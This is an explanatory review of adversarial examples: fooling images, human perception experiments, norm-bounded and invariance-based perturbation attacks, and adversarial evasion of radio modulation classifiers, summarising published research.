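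An above-chance score in a forced choice may come from a colour or shape that the image shares with the class, or from something people don't consciously notice. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle changes to photographs can influence people's judgements too. A score at chance is easier to interpret. If people can't pick out the right static even with photographs of the class beside it, they almost certainly don't see the object in it.

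Measuring what people see requires letting them reject every label.

### Images on which two networks disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) let people reject every class. For each picture, participants rated the probability that each of ten classes was present, from 0% to 100% in five steps. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so a participant could give every class zero. The researchers also let their networks reject every class, by replacing softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each one.

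Their pictures were designed to make two networks disagree. To make network A report a 7 and network B report a 3, they started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the score

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1 - p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1 - p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability network A gives to a 7 being present. If A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7, the score is the smallest of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, or 0.80. They kept images that scored at least 0.75. Since the networks contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the search doesn't need to know which. People's ratings can settle that afterwards.

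For MNIST, 30 people rated 100 real digits and 720 such images, made using every pair of nine models. When both models were ordinary classifiers, people generally saw nothing meaningful in the images. This was true even for a network that had trained on many kinds of non-digits, so here too, training on rubbish images failed to stop an attack aimed at the retrained network.

The images almost always showed a recognisable digit when one of the pair was a generative model, which scores a digit by how well a model of that digit accounts for the whole picture. The digit shown matched the generative model's label. Adversarial training had a smaller effect. When it limited the total size of the alterations, traces of digits appeared, and people's answers tended to match the adversarially trained network's. A network whose training had instead limited the change to each pixel predicted people's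 ratings significantly worse than the best model.

Adversarial training helped more on CIFAR-10, where 60 people took part. Both adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary classifiers did. The best model overall was a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are. But when Golan and colleagues looked only at the controversial images, the hybrid had no significant advantage over the adversarially trained networks.

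On both datasets, the average ratings of other people predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. People therefore agreed about these odd images in ways that no model captured. On real photographs, the model closest to people was an ordinary classifier pretrained on ImageNet, so similar answers on normal pictures don't reliably predict similar answers on strange ones.

Golan and colleagues measured agreement as a correlation between ratings and model outputs. This correlation is a good way to rank models, but it doesn't give the share of images in which people saw nothing.

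*Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) extends the approach to brain scans, using sounds instead of pictures. Standard and adversarially robust models predicted nearly identical brain responses to natural sounds, so the researchers designed new sounds to tell the models apart.

### Noise that matches a photograph inside the network

A different method starts from a real photograph, so there is a correct answer to test people against. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used what they call model metamers. These are images that look different from a photograph but produce almost the same response inside a network. The method has three steps:

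1. Show the network a photograph, such as one of an elephant, and record the activity $A$ of every unit at a chosen stage.
2. Start from random noise, whose activity at that stage is $A'$.
3. Change the noise by gradient descent for 24,000 steps to make $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$ as small as possible.

Later stages receive only the chosen stage's output, so they also respond in almost the same way, and the network labels the finished image an elephant. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should see an elephant too.

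About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. Images made to match a photograph at an early stage of the network still looked like it, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for images matched at later stages, and for the last stages it was close to chance in all ten standard vision networks tested. People's mistakes followed no reliable pattern either. Many of these images look like noise, and they are in effect fooling images, since the network responds to them much as it does to the original photograph.

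With only 0.3 seconds to look, people might have missed something they would have seen with more time, and Zhou and Firestone's participants had no such limit. But in a pilot of the 0.3-second task, people recognised about 89% of ordinary photographs, so that is enough time for a clear picture.

Adversarial training made the images from late stages significantly easier to recognise in every network that Feather and colleagues tried, while training on random alterations of the same size did not. People still recognised these images less often than photographs, and Feather and colleagues note that having only 16 options inflates the scores, because people can sometimes guess the category of a badly distorted image. The recognisable pictures from adversarially trained networks that Engstrom and Santurkar printed as examples in their papers therefore reflect a real but partial effect on viewers.

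Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted perturbations better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant to perturbations and to fooling images, but people recognised one network's metamers far more often than the other's. A network can therefore pass the usual tests of a defence and still accept images that people can't interpret.

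Other networks generally could not recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 either. Across 219 stages of many vision networks, people tended to recognise the metamers that other networks also recognised. Dujmović's group found that images that ten networks agreed on were no clearer to people, but it had selected only evolved patterns and removed the ones that showed their class. Feather and colleagues' images range from near-copies of photographs to noise. Agreement between networks can distinguish photographs from noise even if it helps little in judging a strange pattern.

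People might also differ in which image changes they can't see, so that one person's metamer would look like noise to everyone else. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this, because their method needs access to every unit in the system. *MAME*, a more recent method, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### What "unrecognisable" can mean

A fooling image can share colours or shapes with its target class and still be unrecognisable. "Unrecognisable" cannot be defined as people failing to choose the right label from a list, because the result depends heavily on the other labels.

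It is more useful to define a fooling image as one in which people who are free to answer "none of these" don't report seeing any of the classifier's classes. By this standard, the chain-link fence is not a fooling image, even though a search for fooling images produced it. Static generated using gradients is the clearest example, and the golden blob probably qualifies too, since most people would call it a blob if no one had mentioned bagels.

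The definition has to cover every class, because people can disagree with the network's label and still recognise something in the image. If people see a penguin in a picture that the network labels a robin, none of them agree with the network, but the picture is recognisable and the network has made an ordinary mistake. Most of the experiments by Zhou and Firestone and by Dujmović and colleagues measured agreement with a single label, so they can't distinguish such a mistake from an image in which people see nothing. Golan's rating scale can, and the natural measure would be the share of viewers who rate every class zero.

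The share of people who recognise a fooling image will rarely be exactly 0% or 100%, and it may change with viewing time and practice. A claim that an image is unrecognisable is therefore only as reliable as the test behind it, including how many people looked, for how long, and which answers they could give. For most fooling images in the research literature, the only recorded viewers are the researchers who made them.

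## Attacks that must leave the image recognisable to people

Someone searching for a fooling image has one aim. The attacker picks a target class $t$ and looks through all possible images for one that the classifier assigns to $t$ with high confidence:

$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} \; p_t(x)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $p_t(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in $t$. The formula doesn't require the image to be recognisable to people, and the results usually aren't, because a search over all images rarely ends at a recognisable one.

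A perturbation attack starts from a real picture $x_0$ with a correct label $y$. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the usual version as a search for the change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss $L$:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; L(x_0 + \delta,\, y)$$

The altered picture should still look like a $y$ to people. An attack program cannot have a person check this after every step, so it limits the size of the change to $\epsilon$ instead.

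*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a notation that covers both problems. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's label for an image and $O(x)$ the label people would give it, with $O(x) = \bot$ if they would give none. In the broadest sense, an adversarial input is one for which $f(x) \neq O(x)$. For a fooling image, $O(x) = \bot$. For a successful perturbation, $O(x_0 + \delta)$ is still $y$ but $f(x_0 + \delta)$ is not. The norm limit amounts to assuming that $O$ stays the same everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the starting picture.

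### Measuring the size of a change

A norm is a formula that turns a whole list of changes into one number. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Some attacks simply count the altered pixels, which researchers call the $L_0$ norm.

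These limits allow different changes. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a Euclidean limit of 6 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by about 0.11, or turn 12 black pixels white and leave the rest alone. A max-norm limit of 0.11 allows the first change but not the second.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by the precision of image files, arguing that a classifier shouldn't respond to differences too small for the file to record. Their ImageNet example used an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which is close to that precision. For MNIST they used 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. At that limit, softmax regression misclassified 99.9% of the test digits altered by FGSM, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another maxout network, trained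 on such digits, misclassified 17.9%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was still 81.4%.

These figures date from 2014 and matter now mainly because they set the pattern for later tests. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whose paper Goodfellow co-wrote, the norm limit was meant as an easily scored toy problem. Testers could give any picture close enough to a labelled one the same label without looking at it. Researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems, but the best defences were trained directly on the norm-limited attack and didn't seem to help much against anything else.

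### Similar pictures that are far apart

Most people won't notice if someone shifts a photograph sideways by one pixel. But almost every pixel now holds its neighbour's value, which is very different wherever there is a sharp edge, so the norm of the change is large.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers with only rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the picture's width or height. They tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted the classifier as wrong if any of them fooled it. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Following the gradient was much less effective than trying every combination, because the search kept getting stuck. Resistance to pixel changes gave little protection against rotation.

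A viewer would notice that a picture of a dog had been tilted by 30 degrees but would still recognise the dog, so the attack meets the requirement. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 pictures from this kind of attack. Each differed from its original in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, with a Euclidean distance of at least 15.8 and at least one value changed by 0.87 or more, so no ordinary norm limit would have allowed them.

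### Different pictures that are close together

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite failure, in which a change within the limit alters what people see. They recruited 399 people online and asked them to label pictures using a list of ten classes. Some people saw untouched pictures, and others saw ordinary adversarial examples. The rest saw pictures that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network. These were about as far from the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples were. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

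| Size of the change | Dataset | Untouched | Ordinary attack | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| At most 0.1 per value | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team turned digits into other digits by hand, changing about 35 of 784 pixels on average. People were nearly as confident in their answers for the edited digits as for the untouched ones. An ordinary attack that changed slightly more pixels had no measurable effect on people, so the number of altered pixels is a very poor guide to whether people will still recognise the original digit.

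The limit of 0.1 was large, at about 25 brightness levels, or three times the 8/255 that many later tests use. Even the ordinary attack made people less accurate at that limit, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller limits might leave people unaffected. They also measured only whether people gave the same label, so an obviously damaged picture could pass their test.

Replacing the norm with a better formula is difficult. One candidate, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives 1 for identical pictures. Sharif and colleagues found that swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig gave an SSIM of 0.95, while adding noise to the original photograph gave 0.87. A picture of a different person therefore scored as more similar to the original than a noisy picture of the same person.

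Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Anyone who had one could store one labelled example of each class and correctly classify every new picture by giving it the label of the nearest example.

### When the picture changes and the label doesn't

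The digits that misled people in Sharif's study also misled the network, but a classifier can also fail by not responding to a change. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its output to the picture. The output contains the 1,000 logits and a long remainder that plays no part in the classification. They combined the logits from one photograph with the remainder from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

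This classifier was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152. The method resembles the one behind the model metamers described earlier, except that people see the wrong object instead of noise.

Jacobsen and colleagues called these pictures invariance-based adversarial examples. They differ from the pictures made by perturbation attacks only in where the attacker starts. For example, people may see a dog in a picture that a network labels a cat. A perturbation attack makes such a picture by altering a photograph of a dog so that the network's label changes but people still see a dog, while an invariance-based attack alters a photograph of a cat so that people see a dog but the network's label stays the same.

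Training a classifier to ignore small changes can make this second failure more common. An extreme case, from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), is a classifier that gives every picture the same label. No perturbation can change its answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the picture at all. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, which removes most small perturbations. But if someone adds strokes of brightness 0.49 to a 1, people may read a 4 while the network still receives a plain 1.

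Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST within the usual norm limits. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then changed the original to look more like it. They also made some images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

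With a max-norm limit of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of images and the handmade ones on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%. An automated attack that limited the number of altered pixels succeeded on 55%, changing about 26 pixels on average.

A network adversarially trained for a limit of 0.3 matched people's new label on none of the automatically generated images that had changed people's label at that limit, while an undefended network matched it on 33%. There were few images, but a difference in this direction makes sense because adversarial training had taught the network to keep the original label throughout this range. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended ones.

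Another network was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 50 handmade images within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. On the 100 automated images, it kept the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time. The proof was correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong wherever the change had turned one digit into another.

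A change of 0.4 is very large, and MNIST digits are easy to redraw. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which defences worked well enough for the problem to show clearly. They also cite signs of the problem in photographs. For example, a change of 16/255 per value can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and ImageNet has classes for both cats and shower curtains. Random noise of the same size does not change what people think the image shows.

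A defender can therefore set the limit too high as well as too low. A classifier trained with a small limit may still fail on harmless changes outside it, such as rotations, while a large limit adds training pictures whose correct label has changed. Since norms don't match human judgement, no single limit avoids both problems. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

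### From a real photograph to a fooling image

Tramèr's definition of an invariance-based example requires people to see a different class in the altered picture. Without that requirement, they could also see nothing at all, and the result would be a fooling image made from a real photograph. Borji proposed this attack in 2022, four years before the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier. It looks for an image $x'$ that satisfies

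$$D(x, x') > \epsilon_l \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') = y$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon_l$ is large enough that people should no longer recognise the original.

The 2022 version used FGSM with the sign reversed:

$$x' \leftarrow x' - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x', y)\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.9 and pixel values clipped to the range from 0 to 1, a black pixel either stays at 0 or rises to 0.9, and a white one stays at 1 or drops to 0.1. After one step, a viewer sees mostly the pattern of the gradient's signs, with only a trace of the digit. A small MNIST network still gave the original label to about 75% of these images, and to more than 99% after five steps.

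Borji gave people's accuracy on the one-step images as 0% without testing anyone. The procedure also had no step to enforce the definition's minimum distance, but the 2026 version added one. Borji's later paper cites an extension to ImageNet in which the images transferred between networks much less often than ordinary adversarial examples do.

The attack connects the two kinds of adversarial input because both can start from the same photograph and use the same gradient. One kind makes the network mislabel the photograph after a change so small that people still recognise it. With the other, the network still labels the photograph correctly, although the change is so large that people can't recognise it. People judge the result as they would any other static, even though it began as a photograph.

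### Small changes also affect people

Norm limits are meant to keep an attack from changing how people judge an image. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people each picture for about 0.07 seconds, replaced it with a burst of noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers altered some of the pictures by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels to make ten networks choose the wrong class. Each network had an extra first layer that imitated the blur of human peripheral vision.

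Any visible noise might make a brief glimpse harder to interpret, so the researchers included two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version had the same amount of noise but almost no effect on networks, and people made more mistakes with the perturbation the right way up. In the other control, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered towards "dog". They chose the target class more often than chance, so the noise did more than hide the picture.

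In an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, Veerabadran and colleagues report an error rate about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down noise. Elsayed and colleagues had concluded that the pictures didn't fool people who had unlimited time. In a later test without a time limit, though, people confused cats and dogs 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the control. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such strong noise may simply have covered important parts of the pictures.

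They therefore ran further experiments with much smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, each altered towards a different class. One block asked which version looked more like a cat, and another asked which looked more like a truck. If people had merely preferred the clearer version, they would have chosen it whichever question they were asked.

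People chose the version altered towards the named class about 56% of the time across changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and 52% of the time at 2 levels, compared with 50% by chance. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people at 2 levels was small (a Cohen's $d$ of 0.18, where psychologists usually count 0.2 as small) but statistically reliable.

People made few mistakes when they only had to label a single altered picture, even at 16 levels. A small norm limit therefore keeps pictures recognisable, so an altered omelette still looks like one. But the change may influence people anyway, particularly when the picture itself gives them no reason to prefer either answer.

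### Which changes do people notice?

People can still recognise an image when they can see that it has been changed, and recent studies disagree on how large a change can be before people notice it. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people that used a change of 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed picture. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a majority of six US election security experts accepted 16/255 as imperceptible. The experts viewed physical examples, so the limit probably depends on the material as well as the viewer.

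How visible the changes are also depends on the attack method. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks, all limited to changes of at most 16 brightness levels. Ten people each saw ten pictures from every attack and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and only about 30% from each of the two least visible. These percentages rank the attacks against each other but aren't detection rates, because all 40 pictures were altered and people had to pick half. In a separate test with untouched pictures mixed in, people identified 42% of the altered pictures when the limit was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8.

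Some researchers now report image-similarity scores alongside the norm. One such score, LPIPS, compares pictures using features learned by a neural network, and is higher when the pictures differ more. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), perturbations of 8/255 had an average LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006, while cropping two pixels and resizing gave 0.074. The paper calls the perturbation small but does not claim it is invisible. In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, average LPIPS rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

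Other attacks drop the norm limit and aim for changes that look natural, such as different colours or textures. Their inventors have often called the results imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings from members of the public and found that people could easily tell the altered pictures from authentic ones.

### What an attacker is free to submit

Whether a visible change matters depends on the attacker's goal. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the inputs they could use and looked for a realistic example of each type.

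| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks real | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
| Any input with the required content | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still works |
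| Any input at all | A face, mask or picture that unlocks a stolen phone |

Fooling images belong in the last row. They are useful to an attacker when no one is watching, or when no one watching will intervene. Static held up to a camera could defeat an unattended face-recognition gate, but a guard who saw it would likely stop the attacker.

The attacker streaming the boxing match mainly needs it to be watchable and to get past the filter. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a crop or a thick border, so hiding the change is at most a secondary goal. Human perception may not matter at all for malware, which has to keep working, or for a radio signal, which must deliver its message within a power limit.

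Gilmer and colleagues found that making an attack invisible could help many attackers, for example by delaying detection, but that none of the realistic cases they considered required it. They also doubted the usual example, a stop sign subtly changed to fool a self-driving car. An attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

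An attacker who can choose the starting picture may not need to change it. If a classifier gets 5% of ordinary pictures wrong, an attacker who submits ordinary pictures one after another will find a mistake after 20 tries on average. A defence that resists small perturbations but raises the ordinary error rate makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how far resistance to small changes extends to other changes by attacking the leading MNIST defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its max-norm limit. They changed only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels near it alone. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network. This took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

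Their search for realistic cases ended in 2018, so it can't rule out later ones. For instance, someone who wants an AI-generated picture to pass as a photograph has to fool both a detector and human viewers, and visible noise could give it away. But this attacker can still choose the picture, which only has to look real, not be indistinguishable from a particular original.

Goodfellow's co-authors had argued that a classifier with more mistakes overall should be easier to attack, but he thought it mattered more how easily an attacker could find and repeat a mistake. The images that FGSM produces are a tiny share of all possible images, yet anyone with the network's weights can make one in a single step. He recommended choosing a defence according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison of ImageNet-style trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images,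 a defended model's extra mistakes on ordinary images were worth accepting only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

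## Fooling a radio eavesdropper while still delivering the message

In radio, an attacker can have a second goal besides fooling a classifier, which is to deliver a message, and success at this is easy to measure. Suppose a transmitter sends data to a friendly receiver while an eavesdropper listens. To recover the data, the eavesdropper must first identify the modulation, the way the transmitter encodes bits in the wave. A neural network can do this from a short stretch of signal. The transmitter, who is the attacker here, can try to fool the network by altering the signal, but the friendly receiver gets the altered signal too and may misread some of the bits.

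Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, measured how much this evasion impairs the intended receiver's reception. They call the transmitter the adversary because it attacks the eavesdropper's classifier, but they don't favour either side. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, treat the same attack as a defence that complements encryption, because an eavesdropper who can't identify the modulation is unlikely to recover even the encrypted bits.

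### How a wave carries bits

A transmitter can vary a radio wave's strength and its phase, which is how far the wave is through its cycle at a given moment. Engineers record both with a pair of numbers called an IQ sample. The two numbers, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature), are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The point's distance from the origin gives the strength, and its angle gives the phase. The network in the main experiments by Flowers and colleagues takes 128 samples at a time, or 256 numbers, about a third as many as in an MNIST digit.

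A modulation scheme is an agreed set of points, called symbols, each standing for a group of bits. BPSK uses two opposite phases, QPSK four and 8PSK eight. QAM16 uses a four-by-four grid of points that differ in strength as well as phase. The receiver picks the symbol nearest to the point it measures, so it makes a mistake when something pushes that point across the boundary with a neighbouring symbol. The last column of the table gives the distance from a symbol to the nearest boundary when the average energy per symbol is 1.

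| Scheme | Symbols | Bits per symbol | Distance to nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| QPSK | 4 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 8PSK | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| QAM16 | 16 | 4 | 0.32 |

Schemes that carry more bits per symbol therefore tolerate less disturbance. The usual measure of the damage is the bit error rate (BER), the fraction of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly. A receiver that guessed every bit would have a BER of 50%.

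Engineers express power ratios in decibels (dB). The value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 dB, a ratio of 100 is 20 dB, and each extra 3 dB roughly doubles the ratio. The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the random noise at a receiver. At 0 dB the two powers are equal.

### Why fooling the classifier comes second

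An attacker who makes a fooling image or rubbish example may want only a confident label. Flowers and colleagues argue that in general "fooling a classifier is a secondary goal", which the attacker must balance against a primary one. In vision the primary goal is to preserve what people see in the picture, and in their radio setting it is to get information to the friendly receiver.

Evasion is secondary to delivering the message, even though the transmitter alters its signal only because of the eavesdropper. If evasion were the only goal, the transmitter could switch itself off. A signal could be built from noise so that the classifier labels it QPSK with complete confidence, but it would contain no message for the receiver to recover. Flowers and colleagues therefore leave attacks that start from noise out of their list of threats.

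A transmitter with data to send always has to deliver it, but only some image attackers face a similar constraint. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone, for example, can show it any picture.

In symbols, let $x$ be the original signal, $s$ its modulation, $f$ the eavesdropper's classifier, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the noise at the receiver and the eavesdropper. The transmitter looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

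$$\min_\delta \; \Pr\big[f(x + \delta + z_2) = s\big] \quad \text{while} \quad \mathrm{BER}(x + \delta + z_1) \le b$$

where $b$ is the highest bit error rate it can accept. This has the same form as a perturbation attack on a picture, with decoding in place of human judgement. The big practical difference is that a program can decode the message and count the wrong bits, but it can't check what people see in a picture.

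### From a step size to a power ratio

Flowers and colleagues used FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. In radio, the size of a change matters mainly relative to the signal's power, so they replaced the usual limit on $\epsilon$ with a power ratio.

FGSM changes I and Q by $\epsilon$ each, which gives the perturbation an energy of $2\epsilon^2$ per sample. If a symbol lasts $s$ samples, that makes $2s\epsilon^2$ per symbol (here $s$ is a number of samples, not the modulation). The signal itself has an energy of 1 per symbol. For a signal-to-perturbation ratio of $R$ decibels, the perturbation must have an energy of $10^{-R/10}$, so

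$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{10^{-R/10}}{2s}}$$

With $R = 10$ and $s = 8$, $\epsilon$ is 0.079. A lower $R$ means a stronger attack. The perturbation has 10% of the signal's power at $R = 10$, about 40% at $R = 4$, and the same power as the signal at $R = 0$. Even at $R = 10$ the perturbation is not subtle, since it is about a third as large as a typical sample.

When the attacker could alter the classifier's input directly, without a radio link, $R = 10$ was enough to push accuracy below that of random guessing among 11 modulation types. Random noise needed about 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to reduce accuracy by the same amount.

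An $\epsilon$ of 0.079 is much larger than the 0.007 that changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. Flowers and colleagues caution that the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but they suspected that the number of inputs contributed, as Goodfellow's argument about small changes adding up would predict. A longer input gives the eavesdropper more evidence, but it also gives the transmitter more numbers to alter. They trained three versions of their network to read 128, 256 and 512 samples. On nearly clean signals, the network with the longest input was the most accurate. When $R$ fell below 15 dB, the order reversed and the network with the shortest input was the most accurate.

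### What the receiver loses

Flowers and colleagues then simulated the whole link, with noise at both ends. The friendly receiver was synchronised with the transmitter and had the details of the modulation, but had no information about the perturbation.

BPSK gave the best results for the transmitter. At $R = 4$, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell to about 0% with no noticeable increase in bit errors, but only when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 15 dB. On noisier links, the transmitter needed more power to offset the added bit errors. At $R = 8$, it had to raise its signal-to-noise ratio by about 2 dB, which takes 58% more power, to match the bit error rate of an unaltered signal at 10 dB. An eavesdropper with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB still identified BPSK 20% of the time. Reducing that to zero required a perturbation at $R = 4$ and about 4 dB of extra power. For QPSK, the transmitter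 needed 4 dB of extra power just to get the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%.

The attack worked badly for schemes with more symbols. At $R = 4$, QAM16 had a bit error rate of about 16% even without noise, and at $R = 0$ about 25%. The distances in the earlier table show why. If the perturbation at $R = 4$ pushes in one direction for a whole symbol, and we ignore the smooth shape of real radio pulses, it moves the point by about 0.45 along each axis. This is too little to move a BPSK or QPSK point across a boundary, but more than enough for QAM16. BPSK also has the advantage that its receiver uses only I, so the half of the perturbation that falls on Q has no effect.

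For QAM16, these strong attacks were worse than no attack, because at the same bit error rate the eavesdropper was more accurate on an altered signal than on an unaltered one weakened by noise. Weaker perturbations could still fool an eavesdropper with clear reception. Flowers and colleagues suggest that when the eavesdropper's reception is already poor, the transmitter may do better by lowering its power or steering its beam away.

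### When the eavesdropper is slightly out of step

The transmitter calculates its perturbation for particular blocks of 128 samples. An eavesdropper has to estimate when the transmission starts, so it will usually divide the signal at different places. At $R = 12$, shifting the blocks by four samples, which is half a symbol, raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by as much as 20%. The same shift had little effect on its accuracy with unaltered signals.

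Errors in frequency had a similar effect. The eavesdropper's network had learned to tolerate frequency errors of up to 1% of the sampling rate, but an error of 0.1% raised its accuracy on the altered signals by about 10%. The perturbation's effect therefore depends on details that the eavesdropper gets slightly wrong by accident.

Flowers and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could exploit this by classifying several shifted copies of the signal and comparing the results. They gave the transmitter a large advantage by assuming it knew the weights of the eavesdropper's classifier. They also simulated only noise, timing errors and frequency errors, leaving out echoes from buildings and other obstacles.

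### Training an attack on both goals

FGSM takes no account of the message, so the bit errors are a side effect. A second 2019 paper by Flowers, Buehrer and Headley introduced a "communications-aware" attack, in which a neural network learns to alter the signal with both goals in mind. DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, developed it further. Their network takes in the clean signal and puts out the altered one, and it learns by minimising

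$$\alpha L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{comm}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{pwr}}$$

where the three weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The three losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\log(1 - p_s), \qquad L_{\mathrm{comm}} = b_r \,\lvert S - S' \rvert, \qquad L_{\mathrm{pwr}} = \frac{E_p}{E_s}$$

The evasion loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ rises with $p_s$, the eavesdropper's confidence in the true modulation, from 0.1 when $p_s$ is 10% to 2.3 when it is 90%. The power loss is the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's energy.

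The communication loss is less direct, because the bit error rate $b_r$ has no useful gradient. As the signal changes gradually, the decoded bits usually stay the same until one suddenly flips. DelVecchio and colleagues therefore multiply $b_r$ by the distance between the original symbols $S$ and the altered symbols $S'$, which changes smoothly. The distance determines which way the network moves the symbols, and the error rate determines how strongly. If the receiver makes no errors, this loss is zero however far the symbols have moved.

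Once trained, the network alters each block in a single pass, while a gradient attack needs a new calculation for every block. The training included random time shifts of up to one symbol, so the attack had to work against an eavesdropper that was not synchronized with the signal.

Raising $\gamma$ reduced the receiver's errors but made the eavesdropper more accurate. The transmitter can choose a balance between delivering the message and fooling the eavesdropper, though the method doesn't remove the conflict between these goals.

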